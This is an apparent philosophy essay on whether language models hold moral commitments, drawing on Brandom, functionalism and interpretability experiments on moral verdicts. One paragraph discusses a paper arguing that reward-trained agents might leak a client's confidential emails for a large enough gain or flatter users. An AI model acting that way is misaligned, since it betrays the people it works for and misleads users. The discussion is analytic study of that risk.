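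Brandom avoids the regress by declining to explain norms in non-normative terms. In his view, people institute norms by treating one another as having commitments and entitlements. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) illustrates the difference between commitment and entitlement with two of his examples. Anyone committed to the claim that a figure is rectangular is also committed to the claim that it is polygonal. Someone who sees a red sunrise is entitled to claim that a storm is probable, but may lose that entitlement if the barometer is rising. In a lecture, *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, Brandom (2025) describes the content of sentences as their roles as premises and conclusions.

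Each participant keeps a score of what the others are committed and entitled to. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* explains that the score includes consequential commitments, which follow from what a speaker has said whether or not she recognises them. If she says that lying is always wrong, she is committed to condemning even a lie that saved a refugee. A whole community can be mistaken in this way. A slaveholding society that professes that all people are born free is committed to condemning slavery even before any of its members admits it. This does not explain how a society can be mistaken when its principles are as bad as its conduct.

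Brandom's account does not explain norms in purely natural terms, because entitlement is itself a normative notion. A description of a model's weights and training in terms of physics and statistics will therefore never include commitments, but this is not evidence that the model has none, since the same kind of description of a human speaker would not include them either.

### Keeping score on a chatbot

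Suppose Omar breaks into a pharmacy at night to get medicine for his daughter, and a user asks a chatbot about it. For the moment, the user keeps track of what the chatbot is committed and entitled to say, as she would with a human speaker.

| Move | What happens | The user's score for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot replies that Omar acted wrongly | It is committed to the verdict and to what follows from it, such as that Omar had a reason not to break in |
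| Challenge | Asked why, it replies that breaking into a building is always wrong | It has offered a reason for the verdict, but is now committed to condemning every other break-in |
| Incompatibility | The user points out that it earlier approved of hikers who broke into a cabin to survive a blizzard | It has incompatible commitments and cannot be entitled to all of them |
| Withdrawal | It takes back "always" | It is still committed to the verdict on Omar, but has lost the reason it gave |
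| Repair | It adds that Omar could have called an emergency doctor, whereas the hikers had no alternative | If this is true, it may be entitled to the verdict again |

If the chatbot apologises for "always" and simply repeats that Omar acted wrongly, it has a commitment without an entitlement. According to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), the strength of a speaker's commitment should depend on her entitlements, so a verdict of "plainly wrong" needs better support than one of "probably wrong".

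Muhammad kept score on a real exchange with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025. When asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, the model replied that adults should generally be free to choose, that such companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort", and that regulation was a better response to the risks than a ban. Muhammad then asked it to reconsider, using harsher terms that included "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model accepted that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion, arguing that governments regulate social media rather than ban it. It did not explain why exploitation would call for regulation rather than prohibition.

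In the third prompt, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model acknowledged the conflict and replied that a ban would become more defensible if the harm were severe and widespread, but it never said that its earlier claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing a revision than at making one.

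This is a single exchange with a model that is now a year old, and there may be a more charitable explanation for why the model didn't withdraw its claim. The studies were invented for the test, so "if the data showed this" was a reasonable way to discuss them. A careful person might also keep her claim if she had only been asked to imagine evidence against it. Muhammad concedes that the standard is strict and that people often forget what they said or gloss over having changed their minds.

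Even a perfect withdrawal would not show that the chatbot had any commitments to withdraw, because the user attributed them to it from the start.

### Conformity without rule-following

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, defends a paper's argument that models conform to patterns of good inference without following the norms behind them. In this view, models respond only to statistical norms about which words occur together. When they give reasons or retract claims, they simulate assertion. Sambrotta proposes to call these outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although no agent takes on the commitments. Children learn a language differently, because the adults who correct them treat them as answerable for what they have said. Sambrotta (2023) had already argued in *If God Looked Into AIs* that we cannot hold today's machines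 responsible, because they cannot appreciate punishment or reward as such.

The claim about statistical norms is the weaker part of this case. It describes models in a vocabulary that leaves norms out, but on Brandom's own account a neuroscientist's description of a child would leave them out too. The claim about answerability avoids this problem because it concerns how people treat a speaker and how the speaker can respond.

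Arai and Tsugawa also use Brandom's theory, but they view models more favourably. They argue that the theory suits systems that learn words through their relations to other words. Because it explains content by public commitments rather than mental states, they think we can apply it to models without first deciding whether models have intentions. They propose that what counts as correct for a model emerges from its interaction with the people who evaluate its outputs. But they leave open whether models are rational users of concepts in Brandom's sense. His theory may not require prior mental states, but it still requires participants who can undertake commitments, and Sambrotta disputes whether a model can do so.

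Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that words get their meaning from norm-governed use. People who follow norms leave patterns in their writing, and a model can infer the norms from those patterns. This would explain how a model could learn, for example, that an excuse lessens blame, without ever having blamed anyone. However, an anthropologist can learn a community's taboos from its records without being bound by any of them. In a talk the same year, Gubelmann agreed with the sceptics that models act in accordance with rules but do not follow them, because they cannot decide to break one, for instance by lying. But whether a model can lie depends on whether it has beliefs and intentions, which is part of what is in dispute.

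How well models infer norms from patterns is also uncertain. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a small model in a debate with other models that enforced a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others answered "No response." and withheld reasoning that would have helped it solve the problems. A record of earlier debates was not enough for the small model, or a more powerful one, to learn the 48 rules tested. Adding a component designed to infer the norm helped considerably, although results varied with the kind of rule.

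Wynn and colleagues then gave the group some pointless habits that nobody enforced. The better a system followed the real norm, the more it copied the habits, even when the researchers penalised the copying. In one case the norm required a single symbol, but the system inferred that every response also needed a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". It had failed to distinguish what group members did from what they required, as regularism also fails to do. Components that attended to the refusals copied the habits less. Children copy pointless actions too, but Wynn and colleagues note that they do so less when the action has a downside or another explanation.

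The experiment tested unfamiliar rules about wording that were enforced without explanation. Moral norms usually come with reasons, and models are trained on a great deal of text about them. A model that mistakes a verbal habit for a rule may still distinguish between an act being wrong and it being unusual.

A functionalist would say that a system follows a norm, whatever it is made of, if it draws the right inferences from "wrong", distinguishes requirements from habits, and withdraws verdicts when it loses its reasons for them. In *Sapience without sentience*, a 2026 paper that Sambrotta cites, Simonelli likewise takes an inferentialist approach to models on which conceptual understanding does not require conscious awareness. Functionalism has the advantage of relying on the kind of evidence people use to judge one another.

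Sambrotta replies that behaviour cannot establish that a system has commitments. A functionalist could include other people's conduct in the functional role, so that having commitments would also require users who challenge the system, rely on its answers and hold it to what it has said. Going by Sambrotta's earlier paper, such a system might still lack the ability to appreciate sanctions. But Brandom treats commitments as public statuses, not feelings, so a critic who relies on his theory must also argue that only a system that minds being corrected can have commitments.

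### Whether ratings are correction

Arai and Tsugawa regard negative ratings in post-training as a form of sanction in Brandom's sense. In the standard method, developers use the raters' comparisons between pairs of responses to train a reward model, a separate system that gives each response a score r. The penalty for each comparison is

−ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z))

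The penalty is about 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points more than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points less. Training therefore pushes the scores towards the raters' order of preference. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores, while a further term limits how far it moves from its starting point.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. One rater might reject "stealing the medicine was fine" because it ignores the pharmacy's other patients, and another because it sounds flippant, but both record the same preference. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as reducing a verbal judgement to a single number. Some other methods keep the whole criticism by training on it together with the prompt and the revised answer. This is closer to telling a child that she was unfair because her brother had waited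 longer. However, models trained this way may learn to follow any criticism, even when it is wrong, whereas the child can object that her brother had already had his turn.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares training on ratings to operant conditioning, in which rewards shape the behaviour of a mouse in a maze. If this comparison is right, ratings only produce a regularity in the model's behaviour. But parents also reward and scold children who are too young to understand why, so a history of conditioning does not prevent someone from following norms later.

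Arai and Tsugawa give an example that raises a problem for their own proposal. If raters consistently marked down a model's ethical responses, it would probably start to produce unethical ones. If ratings determined what was correct for the model, those responses would then be correct. Arai and Tsugawa draw on a distinction between the view of a practice's members, who treat its norms as binding, and that of an outsider, who can describe the same practice as a set of dispositions. The raters certainly have the members' view, since they prefer one answer for what they take to be good reasons, but the distinction does not establish that the model has it as well.

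*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė et al., 2026) argues that a reward can teach a norm only as a penalty to be weighed against gains. Its example is an AI agent that negotiates a deal by email and must keep its client's messages confidential. If the agent held confidentiality as a norm, the chance of closing the deal would not count as a reason for disclosure at all, although a threat to someone's safety might. A reward can only penalise disclosure, and a large enough gain outweighs a penalty. The same would apply to a chatbot that earns approval by telling users what they hope to hear, since its training would weigh honesty against their approval.

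Baum and colleagues argue that a constitution does not avoid the problem, because it is one more text that the model receives, and rewards shape how the model responds to it. They acknowledge that their argument concerns what reward training encodes, so something that works like a real constraint could still emerge inside a network. They also acknowledge that this part of the argument does not cover training a model to imitate good examples, because such training does not penalize violations.

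From the raters' point of view, ratings are corrections, because raters judge responses by a standard. Ratings fit Brandom's account less well, because the rating process does not treat the model as having made a claim that it could defend. A user who challenges a verdict in conversation does treat the model this way, and the model can reply with reasons, but the conversation does not normally change its weights. When a parent corrects a child, the exchange of reasons and the lasting effect can be part of the same episode, whereas with a model they mostly occur at different times and involve different people.

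### What a moral judgement would require

Whether this separation matters depends on what a moral judgement is. *Moral inferentialism and moral psychology* (Brown, 2025) compares three accounts. It does not discuss language models, but a model would have to meet different requirements under each account to make a moral judgement.

| Account | What it is to judge a theft wrong | What a model would need |
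|---|---|---|
| Representational belief | To represent the theft as having the property of being wrong | An internal state that represents wrongness and functions as a belief |
| Expressivism | To have a practical attitude against the theft | A state that guides its conduct and other attitudes, as well as its words |
| Inferentialism | To undertake a commitment to reason about what to do in certain ways | A position from which it can undertake, defend and withdraw commitments |

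Brown illustrates inferentialism with gossip. Someone might go straight from "repeating this would gratuitously harm someone" to "I shall not repeat it". The sentence "It is wrong to inflict gratuitous harm" makes that step explicit, so that others can endorse or challenge it. A model that writes the sentence but readily helps a user spread harmful gossip has, at best, failed to live up to its commitment.

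Inferentialists say more about moral language than about moral thought, and Brown examines several ways they might fill the gap. One is to say that to believe something is to be disposed to assert it sincerely. Brown replies that people can have the disposition without the belief, for instance when they unthinkingly repeat what they have heard. They can also have the belief without the disposition, if they need to reflect on their own conduct to discover what they think. Sceptics often accuse models of unthinking repetition, so even a very reliable tendency to output "stealing is wrong" would not overcome their objection.

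Brown's preferred solution is that moral beliefs play a directive role. They help to explain why someone feels guilty, resents another person or gives up dairy products. Expressivists say the same, so Brown doubts that inferentialism offers a simpler account of moral thought. If Brown is right, Arai and Tsugawa cannot leave a model's inner states aside indefinitely. Public scorekeeping might show what a model's verdict commits it to, but thinking the theft wrong would also require a state that directs what the model does.

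The three accounts also give different weight to post-training. If moral judgements are representational beliefs, ratings matter only if they produce states that represent wrongness and not just the raters' disapproval. For an inferentialist, the crucial question is whether raters treat the model as answerable, because merely causing it to give regular verdicts would not give it commitments. If ratings leave a model with a state that steers its advice, plans and actions away from theft, an expressivist has less reason to care that something like conditioning produced that state. The harder question for an expressivist is whether a state that guides conduct this way, but never leads to guilt or resentment, is disapproval.

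## The view that functional analogues are enough for explanation

Explaining why a model output "wrong" may not require deciding whether any of its internal states is disapproval. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose of a drug and he nearly dies. A user describes the case and asks a model for a verdict. The model gives the higher score to "excusable" if the story says that the nurse misread the label, and to "wrong" if it says that she wanted to hurt him. A researcher would explain the difference by describing which parts of the model respond to these details and how they affect the two words' scores.

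The best argument for stopping at functional analogues is that settling whether the model has a mind would not change its verdict. Imagine two models with identical weights, one produced by training and the other by a random number generator, by chance. According to teleosemantics, which bases content on a history of selection, only the trained model has states that are about nurses or harm. Yet both models compute the same probabilities from the same prompt, so whatever makes one verdict more probable than another must be something they share. The same applies to any other proposed requirement for having a mind that could differ while the weights and prompt stayed the same. History does explain why the trained model has its weights. A critic can also still say that a word chosen in this way does not express a moral judgement.

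### Prediction, identity and description

Philosophers have set aside questions about minds in several ways that are easy to confuse. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. Someone taking the physical stance works out the next move from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature. Someone taking the design stance works it out from the program's instructions, assuming that every part works properly. Even in 1971, the best chess computers were too complex for either method to be practical. An opponent did better to take the intentional stance, treating the computer as having information about the board and a goal of winning, and expecting it to make the most rational move.

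Dennett claims only that this strategy works. He says that the decision to adopt the stance is pragmatic, and that the calculation is the same whether we call what we ascribe to the computer beliefs or "belief-analogues". The strategy requires a best move to predict. It suits Marta's case, since nearly everyone would judge her more harshly if she meant to hurt the patient. It is less useful for the theft of medicine for a dying child, where sensible people disagree. It also doesn't help us anticipate design flaws, such as a tendency to change the verdict when "pharmacy" is misspelled in the prompt.

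Functionalists make the bolder claim that a state is a pain or a belief because of its role, meaning its causal relations with stimulation, other mental states and behaviour (*Functionalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). A deliberately simple version defines pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a desire to be rid of it, and wincing or moaning. On this version, any creature with a state in this role is in pain, whether it is made of nerve cells or silicon.

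David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, showed how to define such roles without any mental vocabulary. A very short definition for Marta's case might be:

There are states x and y such that a description of someone planning harm tends to cause x, x tends to cause y, and y tends to cause condemnation of the planner.

In a person, x would be the belief that the harm was intended and y would be disapproval. A model may well have states that fit this sentence, but a serious functionalist definition would be far longer, because a belief affects behaviour only in combination with other states. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gene believes it is going to rain but takes no umbrella, because he enjoys singing in the rain. Similarly, someone who believes Marta meant to harm her patient may report her, avoid her or help her cover it up, depending on what else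 they believe and want.

If a state in a model played the whole role of a belief, functionalists would call it a belief rather than an analogue of one. A state that plays only part of that role can still explain the model's moral verdict if that part includes whatever affects the choice between "wrong" and "excusable".

In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) discuss how to choose a description. They define a level of abstraction as a set of observables. Each observable is a variable with a specified range of values and a statement of which feature it stands for. A wine taster might record sweetness and acidity, while a buyer records the maker, vintage and price. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the taster's is irrelevant to placing an order.

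A poorly chosen level of abstraction can make an orderly system look random. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching a game of chess while seeing only which column each piece is in. A rook that moves along its column seems to stay still, and captures seem to happen at random. Anyone who can also see the rows can reconstruct the game. Similarly, a model's verdicts may look erratic to a user who records only the topic of each prompt, but much less erratic to one who also records whether the harm was intended.

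Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) applies this method to what they call "mind-less morality". They set a threshold on the observables and count an agent as good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it, so an agent needs no mental states to be either. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method to argue that whether a system is a moral agent, and who is responsible for it, depends on whether it is described at the user's level or the designer's. The method therefore doesn't select the right level by itself. If the purpose is to explain a verdict, the observables have to include whatever made the difference to it.

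Any of these positions can be wrong while the others are right. Dennett's chess player is mistaken if the computer makes a different move from the one he predicted. Functionalism could be false even if all such predictions came true, because a state might play the role of pain without being pain. A level of abstraction can be accurate and still be unsuitable for its purpose. Explaining a model's verdicts by functional analogues requires more than successful prediction, since the explanation can be wrong about what happens inside the model, but less than functionalism, since it does not identify anything in the model with a belief.

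*LLMs grasp morality in concept* asks about "sign-object relations" instead of minds. A sign picks out something else for an agent, as a loud noise signifies a threat to an animal. In a language model, the prompt is the sign and the output token is its object. One objection is that people merely ascribe this meaning to the model. The paper replies that people also ascribe meaning to one another. That reply may be fair, but sign-object relations aren't enough to explain a verdict, because a system that outputs "wrong" in response to every prompt has them too. An explanation also has to identify which features of the prompt the output depends on.

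### An analogue for each property

Functional analogues of the three properties would look something like this in a model's verdict on Marta.

| Property | Functional analogue | Example | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | A state that carries information about a morally relevant fact and that the model uses | A state that differs according to whether Marta meant to harm the patient | It takes the value for intended harm when the story describes an accident |
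| Social context | A representation of a role or relationship that shifts the verdict | A state that differs according to whether Marta was the patient's nurse or a visitor | It assigns the nurse's duties to a visitor |
| Normativity | An internal standard of better and worse that governs the verdict and that the model can misapply | A ranking of intended harm as worse than careless harm, and of careless harm as worse than unavoidable harm | The model condemns a careless nurse more harshly than a malicious one because the careless one was rude |

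An internal standard is harder to picture than a state that registers a fact. It might be a direction in the space of hidden states, where acts represented further along it get a higher score for "wrong". To count as a standard, it should affect verdicts on many kinds of act. The model's general ranking of acts should also be able to differ from its output in a particular case, because otherwise the model could never misapply the standard.

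If the model ranks malice as worse than carelessness in hundreds of stories but reverses the order when the careless nurse is rude, rudeness seems to have interfered with its standard. But one could also say that the standard was always partly about rudeness. This is the problem of plus and quus again. Further stories can make one interpretation more plausible without ruling out every alternative.

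### Testing for information about intent

Researchers could test whether a model has a state that registers Marta's intentions by writing minimal pairs, stories that differ only in whether she means to harm the patient or makes a mistake. They would then train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's hidden states which kind of story the model is processing. If the probe also succeeds on new stories, the hidden states meet the information condition.

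Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures this kind of information as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, or how uncertain X is on average, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. If Marta means harm in half of the stories, the uncertainty about her intent is 1 bit. If the probe is right 90% of the time for each kind of story, the uncertainty that remains after seeing its answer is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The probe's answers therefore carry about 0.53 bits of information about intent, and the hidden states must carry at least as much.

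The probe might have learned to detect something that merely accompanies malice, such as the word "deliberately". Researchers could check this with stories that suggest malice in other ways, such as by mentioning that Marta will inherit the patient's house. They could also include accidents in which "deliberately" appears. For example, Marta might deliberately choose the bottle with the correct label, but the pharmacy has filled it with the wrong drug.

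A model's information about intent may be accurate and still have no effect on its verdict. Dennett mentions a man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. In a sense he possesses the information in it, but he can't use it to choose a chess move. *Use and usability* (2026) makes a similar point about brains: information in one area that is unavailable to others has no role in producing or explaining behaviour.

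A model's final hidden state can contain information that does not affect its choice between two words. In the last step, the gap between the words' scores depends on the hidden state h and on the difference between their output vectors. Suppose the seventh entry of h is 1 if the harm was intended and −1 if it was not. If the seventh entry of both output vectors is 0.4, intent adds nothing to the gap. A probe could then read Marta's intentions perfectly from an entry of h that has no effect on which word scores higher. But if the seventh entry is −0.5 in the vector for "excusable" and 0.5 in the vector for "wrong", switching from an accident to intended harm moves the gap by 2 points towards "wrong". At temperature 1, this makes the odds of "wrong" over "excusable" about 7.4 times as high.

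In earlier layers, the effect of a state depends on the layers that follow, so researchers have to change the state and run the rest of the model. To test the use condition, they would give the model a story about an accident and set the state to the value it has for intended harm, leaving other information intact as far as possible. If "wrong" becomes much more probable, the model uses the state. The evidence is stronger if the change also affects related answers, such as whether Marta should be retrained or arrested, but not answers about the size of the dose.

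Millière and Buckner also use grammar to illustrate a test for what caused an error. Suppose a model outputs a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe decodes the subject as plural, and correcting the state makes the model output a singular verb, the wrong value probably caused the error. The same test would work for the story about the pharmacy's mistake. If the model outputs "wrong", the probe decodes the harm as intended, and correcting the state changes the verdict to "excusable", the model misjudged Marta because it misrepresented her intentions. If the probe already decodes the harm as accidental, the verdict has another source, perhaps a standard that treats every dangerous mistake as wrong.

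Philosophers disagree about whether a representation must be capable of error. Harding's 2023 criteria are information, use and misrepresentation, the last of which requires that a representation could in principle be wrong. Yetman leaves this requirement out, partly because a flawed representation can produce reliable success. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly is as good as a perfect map for a driver who never leaves them. Similarly, a model might misrepresent a malicious Marta as careless and still output "wrong", because carelessness alone was enough for that verdict. A probe might find this error, which would not show up in a count of correct verdicts.

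These tests are less strict than the conditions for belief that Herrmann and Levinstein propose in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They point out that two of those conditions, coherence and uniformity, have no counterpart for linguistic features in general. A state that registers intent in stories about hospitals but not in stories about war would not be uniform, yet it could still explain the verdict on Marta.

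### Why matching structure is weaker evidence

Structural analogues, such as a pattern in a model's states that places theft near fraud, are weaker evidence than a successful intervention. One reason is an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's structural realism, the view that our knowledge of the physical world is knowledge of its structure.

Suppose people rank four acts from least to most serious: a white lie, a theft, an assault and a murder. A researcher reports that some relation among four of a model's states matches this ranking. If any relation can count, the report is trivial, because the researcher can pair each state with an act and stipulate that one state ranks above another whenever its act is more serious. She could do the same with any four objects, so the report shows only that the model has at least four states.

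*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) gives the usual reply that a match is far from trivial if researchers restrict which relations count, for instance to distances between vectors. Even then, short lists can match by chance. Four states can fall along a direction in 24 orders, so if the orders were random, about 170 out of 4,000 directions would match the human ranking. Ten acts have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so a chance match is very unlikely.

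A match that is not due to luck may still be irrelevant to the model's verdict. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows an example in which neurons differ slightly in colour. Their hues might happen to mirror a pattern in a person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to hue. Williams also imagines that distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its own patterns, the asteroids do not explain how it catches flies.

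Researchers can test whether a model uses a relation between its states. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capital cities. They extracted the vector that took a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. This often moved the model towards the right capital, such as Beijing for China, though it had no effect in 37% of cases. A model's states for theft and fraud probably lie close together. In a comparable test, a researcher could move the state for theft away from the state for fraud and see whether the model stops treating the two alike.

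Even a relation that the model uses may match human judgements only indirectly. Williams notes that a model's states for colour words resemble the arrangement of the colours themselves, perhaps because the model tracks how people use the words and this usage reflects the colours. A model might likewise place theft near fraud because people write about them in similar ways. The structure would then help explain the model's verdict, but calling it a map of moral similarity would go beyond the evidence.

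### Whether the analogues are too cheap

Functional analogues may seem too easy to find. William Ramsey, quoted by Yetman, complains that researchers now use the term "representation" for almost anything that causally contributes to processing, which makes the term vacuous. Even a thermostat seems to pass the tests above. Its metal strip carries information about the temperature, bending the strip turns the heating on or off, and a lamp placed too close makes the thermostat respond as if the whole room were warm.

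The tests assess explanations, and the thermostat rightly passes them because the bend in its strip explains why the heating came on. The explanation is simple because the thermostat is simple. The thermostat would be a counterexample if the tests were meant to identify minds. A model with an equally minimal state that registered intent would be no closer to having a mind, but its verdict on Marta would still have depended on that state.

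The tests do need to exclude irrelevant causes. Yetman counts a state as representing a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. A printed map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the factory where it was made, but it doesn't represent the ink for a driver who uses the map only to find her way.

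The robustness requirement also helps distinguish a state that registers intent from a look-up table of prompts and verdicts. A model that had memorised verdicts on thousands of stories would not need such a state, but it should do badly on unfamiliar stories. Yetman cites a test of this kind on Othello-GPT, a model trained on transcripts of Othello games. Researchers retrained it without a quarter of the possible lines of play and tested it on ordinary games. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which would be very surprising if it were only looking moves up.

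### Whether causes can show that a verdict is mistaken

Another objection is that a chain of causes can produce a result but cannot make it mistaken. Millière and Buckner accept that probes and interventions alone do not show that a state can be correct or incorrect. The same problem arose with the frog whose nerve cells respond to bees.

Williams makes a similar point about capitals. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard, a model that output "Warsaw" would answer the question incorrectly but correctly predict what people write. In Marta's case, a state that responds to "deliberately chose the bottle" may be registering intent incorrectly or registering a word correctly. Interventions can show what the state responds to and what it affects. A researcher also needs an account of what the state is for, perhaps based on its history of selection or the developers' purposes,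 to call its value an error.

How serious this is depends on the kind of mistake. When a model misreads Marta's intentions, anyone who takes the state to represent intent can check its value against the story. When a model departs from its usual ranking of acts, a researcher can compare that verdict with the model's others. But if the ranking itself is bad, for example because it treats theft as worse than assault, a researcher would need a moral argument to show this, because nothing inside the model can. The same limitation applies to people, since a scan of a judge's brain could not show that her sentence was unjust.

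The objection therefore defeats the claim that functional analogues can establish which verdicts are correct. But it doesn't affect an explanation of why the model output "wrong" instead of "excusable", because that question has an answer whichever verdict is right.

### Predicting, changing, explaining and justifying

Suppose Marta's hospital uses the model to sort reports of medical errors, and the model classifies hers as "wrong". Whether a functional analogue is enough depends on what people at the hospital want from it.

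A manager who only wants to predict the model's verdicts may not need to know about any functional analogue. If the model has condemned 95 of the last 100 nurses whose reports contained the word "deliberately", the manager can expect it to condemn the next nurse whose report contains it. This method will stop working if staff start to avoid the word, but a prediction based on a state that registers intent should still succeed.

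An engineer can change a model's verdict without learning how the model normally reaches it. For example, the engineer could add 3 points to the score of "excusable". At temperature 1, this multiplies the odds of "excusable" over "wrong" by about 20, whether the nurse was malicious or careless. Intervening on a suspected representation of intent gives better evidence of how the model reaches its verdict, but a large enough change might also work by disrupting something else. The engineer would need to show that the effect depends on intent.

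To explain the verdict on Marta, the hospital needs to know why the model answered "wrong" rather than "excusable", and functional analogues can be enough for this. A good explanation might be that the model registered the harm as intended, that its standard ranks intended harm as worse than careless harm, and that it would have been more likely to answer "excusable" if it had registered an accident. If the model samples its answers, this explains why "wrong" was, say, 80% probable, and the random draw explains which answer it gave.

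An explanation of the verdict may not justify it. If Marta meant to harm the patient, the explanation includes a fact that also justifies condemning her. But if the model had condemned her because of her foreign-sounding name, researchers could have explained the verdict just as completely, though it would have been unjustified. Marta may also want someone to answer for the verdict by hearing her side and then defending or withdrawing it. The tests might help her by showing that the model had registered an honest mistake as deliberate, but someone at the hospital would still have to hear her appeal.

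## What experiments inside models show about moral verdicts

Marta's case is invented, but researchers have run similar tests on real models. Some recorded which parts of a model were active while it answered moral questions. Others altered those parts and checked whether the verdict changed. Altering them gives better evidence of which parts a model uses to reach its verdict.

### Recording activity without changing it

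Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, examined a model with 8 billion parameters as it answered 54 moral prompts. Most were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The researchers used Transluce, a platform that lists active neurons with a machine-written description of the text each one responds to. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained certain words.

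About 5% of the listed neurons counted as ethics-related in each group of prompts. Many prominent neuron descriptions matched the prompt's setting instead. The trolley problem activated a large group of neurons described as related to railways, and a story about cannibalism on a stranded spaceship activated a group described as related to cooking. Sports-related descriptions were prominent for 8 of the 17 prompts in one group, including some prompts that had nothing to do with sport.

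Dasdan and colleagues deny that these figures show ethics plays little part in the model's verdicts. A competent judgement about a medical dilemma would presumably draw on representations of illness and treatment, and a neuron that responds to injury could matter more than one that responds to the names of philosophers. The researchers also collected no non-moral prompts for comparison, so 5% may be high, low or typical.

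The ranking of the neurons is similarly hard to interpret. The highest-ranked ethics-related neuron was typically third on the list in the main trolley variants and ninth for the other prompts. But the typical position in the trolley variants drops to sixth or seventh if a single neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people, is not classed as ethics-related. The platform's scores also combine activity during the prompt with activity during the model's reply, so an ethics-related neuron may have responded to moral words that the model had just written.

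The study gives some evidence about what information is present in the model, but none about which information the model uses, because the researchers recorded the model's activity without changing it. The railway neurons might help produce the verdict or might only respond to words about railways, and more recording of the same kind would not show which. The researchers also disclaim any structural analogy between human moral cognition and the model's activity.

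### Copying activity from one prompt to another

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy the activity of one component from the first run into the second, and let the model finish its computation. If the second answer moves towards the first, the component accounts for some of the difference between the two answers.

Liga and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". They scored each prompt by the model's balance of approving over disapproving words. They then ran the model on the mocking prompt, but replaced the output of one attention head with its output from the comforting prompt. For example, using invented figures, if this raised the score for mocking from −0.30 to −0.25, that head had an effect of 0.05 on this pair. They repeated this for each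 head in turn.

Using 73 moral pairs and a set of neutral controls, the researchers selected the ten heads in each of 14 models whose effects differed most between the moral pairs and the controls. This selection doesn't show that the heads are specific to morality, because a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has several features that could explain their effects. It is about a moral matter, it calls for an assessment of someone's conduct by some norm, and it contains the word "morally".

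To separate these explanations, Liga and colleagues wrote new pairs, most of which involve norms other than moral ones or no norm at all.

| What the pair is about | Pairs kept | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80 | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting the tent before a camping trip | Forgetting the tent |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host |
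| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming the hedges of a historic mansion | Hacking the hedges |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting the statistic |
| No one's conduct | 40 | The harvest after steady rain | The harvest after severe drought |

Five people rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing each pair's category, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the raters largely agreed. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much a pair concerned morality, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

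Each pair appeared in two versions, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". If the heads respond to moral content, they should contribute more on moral pairs in both versions. If they respond to norms of any kind, they should contribute as much on etiquette pairs as on moral ones. If they respond to the word "morally", they should contribute little without it. The 14 models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Half were instruction-tuned.

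### Why the size of an effect can mislead

Larger effects on moral pairs than on other pairs are not enough to show that the ten heads are specific to moral judgement. The model may distinguish the two versions of a moral pair more sharply, which would make the effects of nearly all its heads larger.

| | Moral pairs | Etiquette pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of all heads, added up | 2.0 | 1.0 |
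| Effects of the ten heads, added up | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share of the ten heads | 40% | 40% |

The ten heads have twice as large an effect on moral pairs as on etiquette pairs, but the effects of the other heads also double, from 0.6 to 1.2. The doubling therefore doesn't show that the ten heads are specialised for morality. They account for the same share of the total effect on both kinds of pair, so dividing the moral share by the etiquette share gives a ratio of 1. A ratio of 2 would mean that their share was twice as large on moral pairs.

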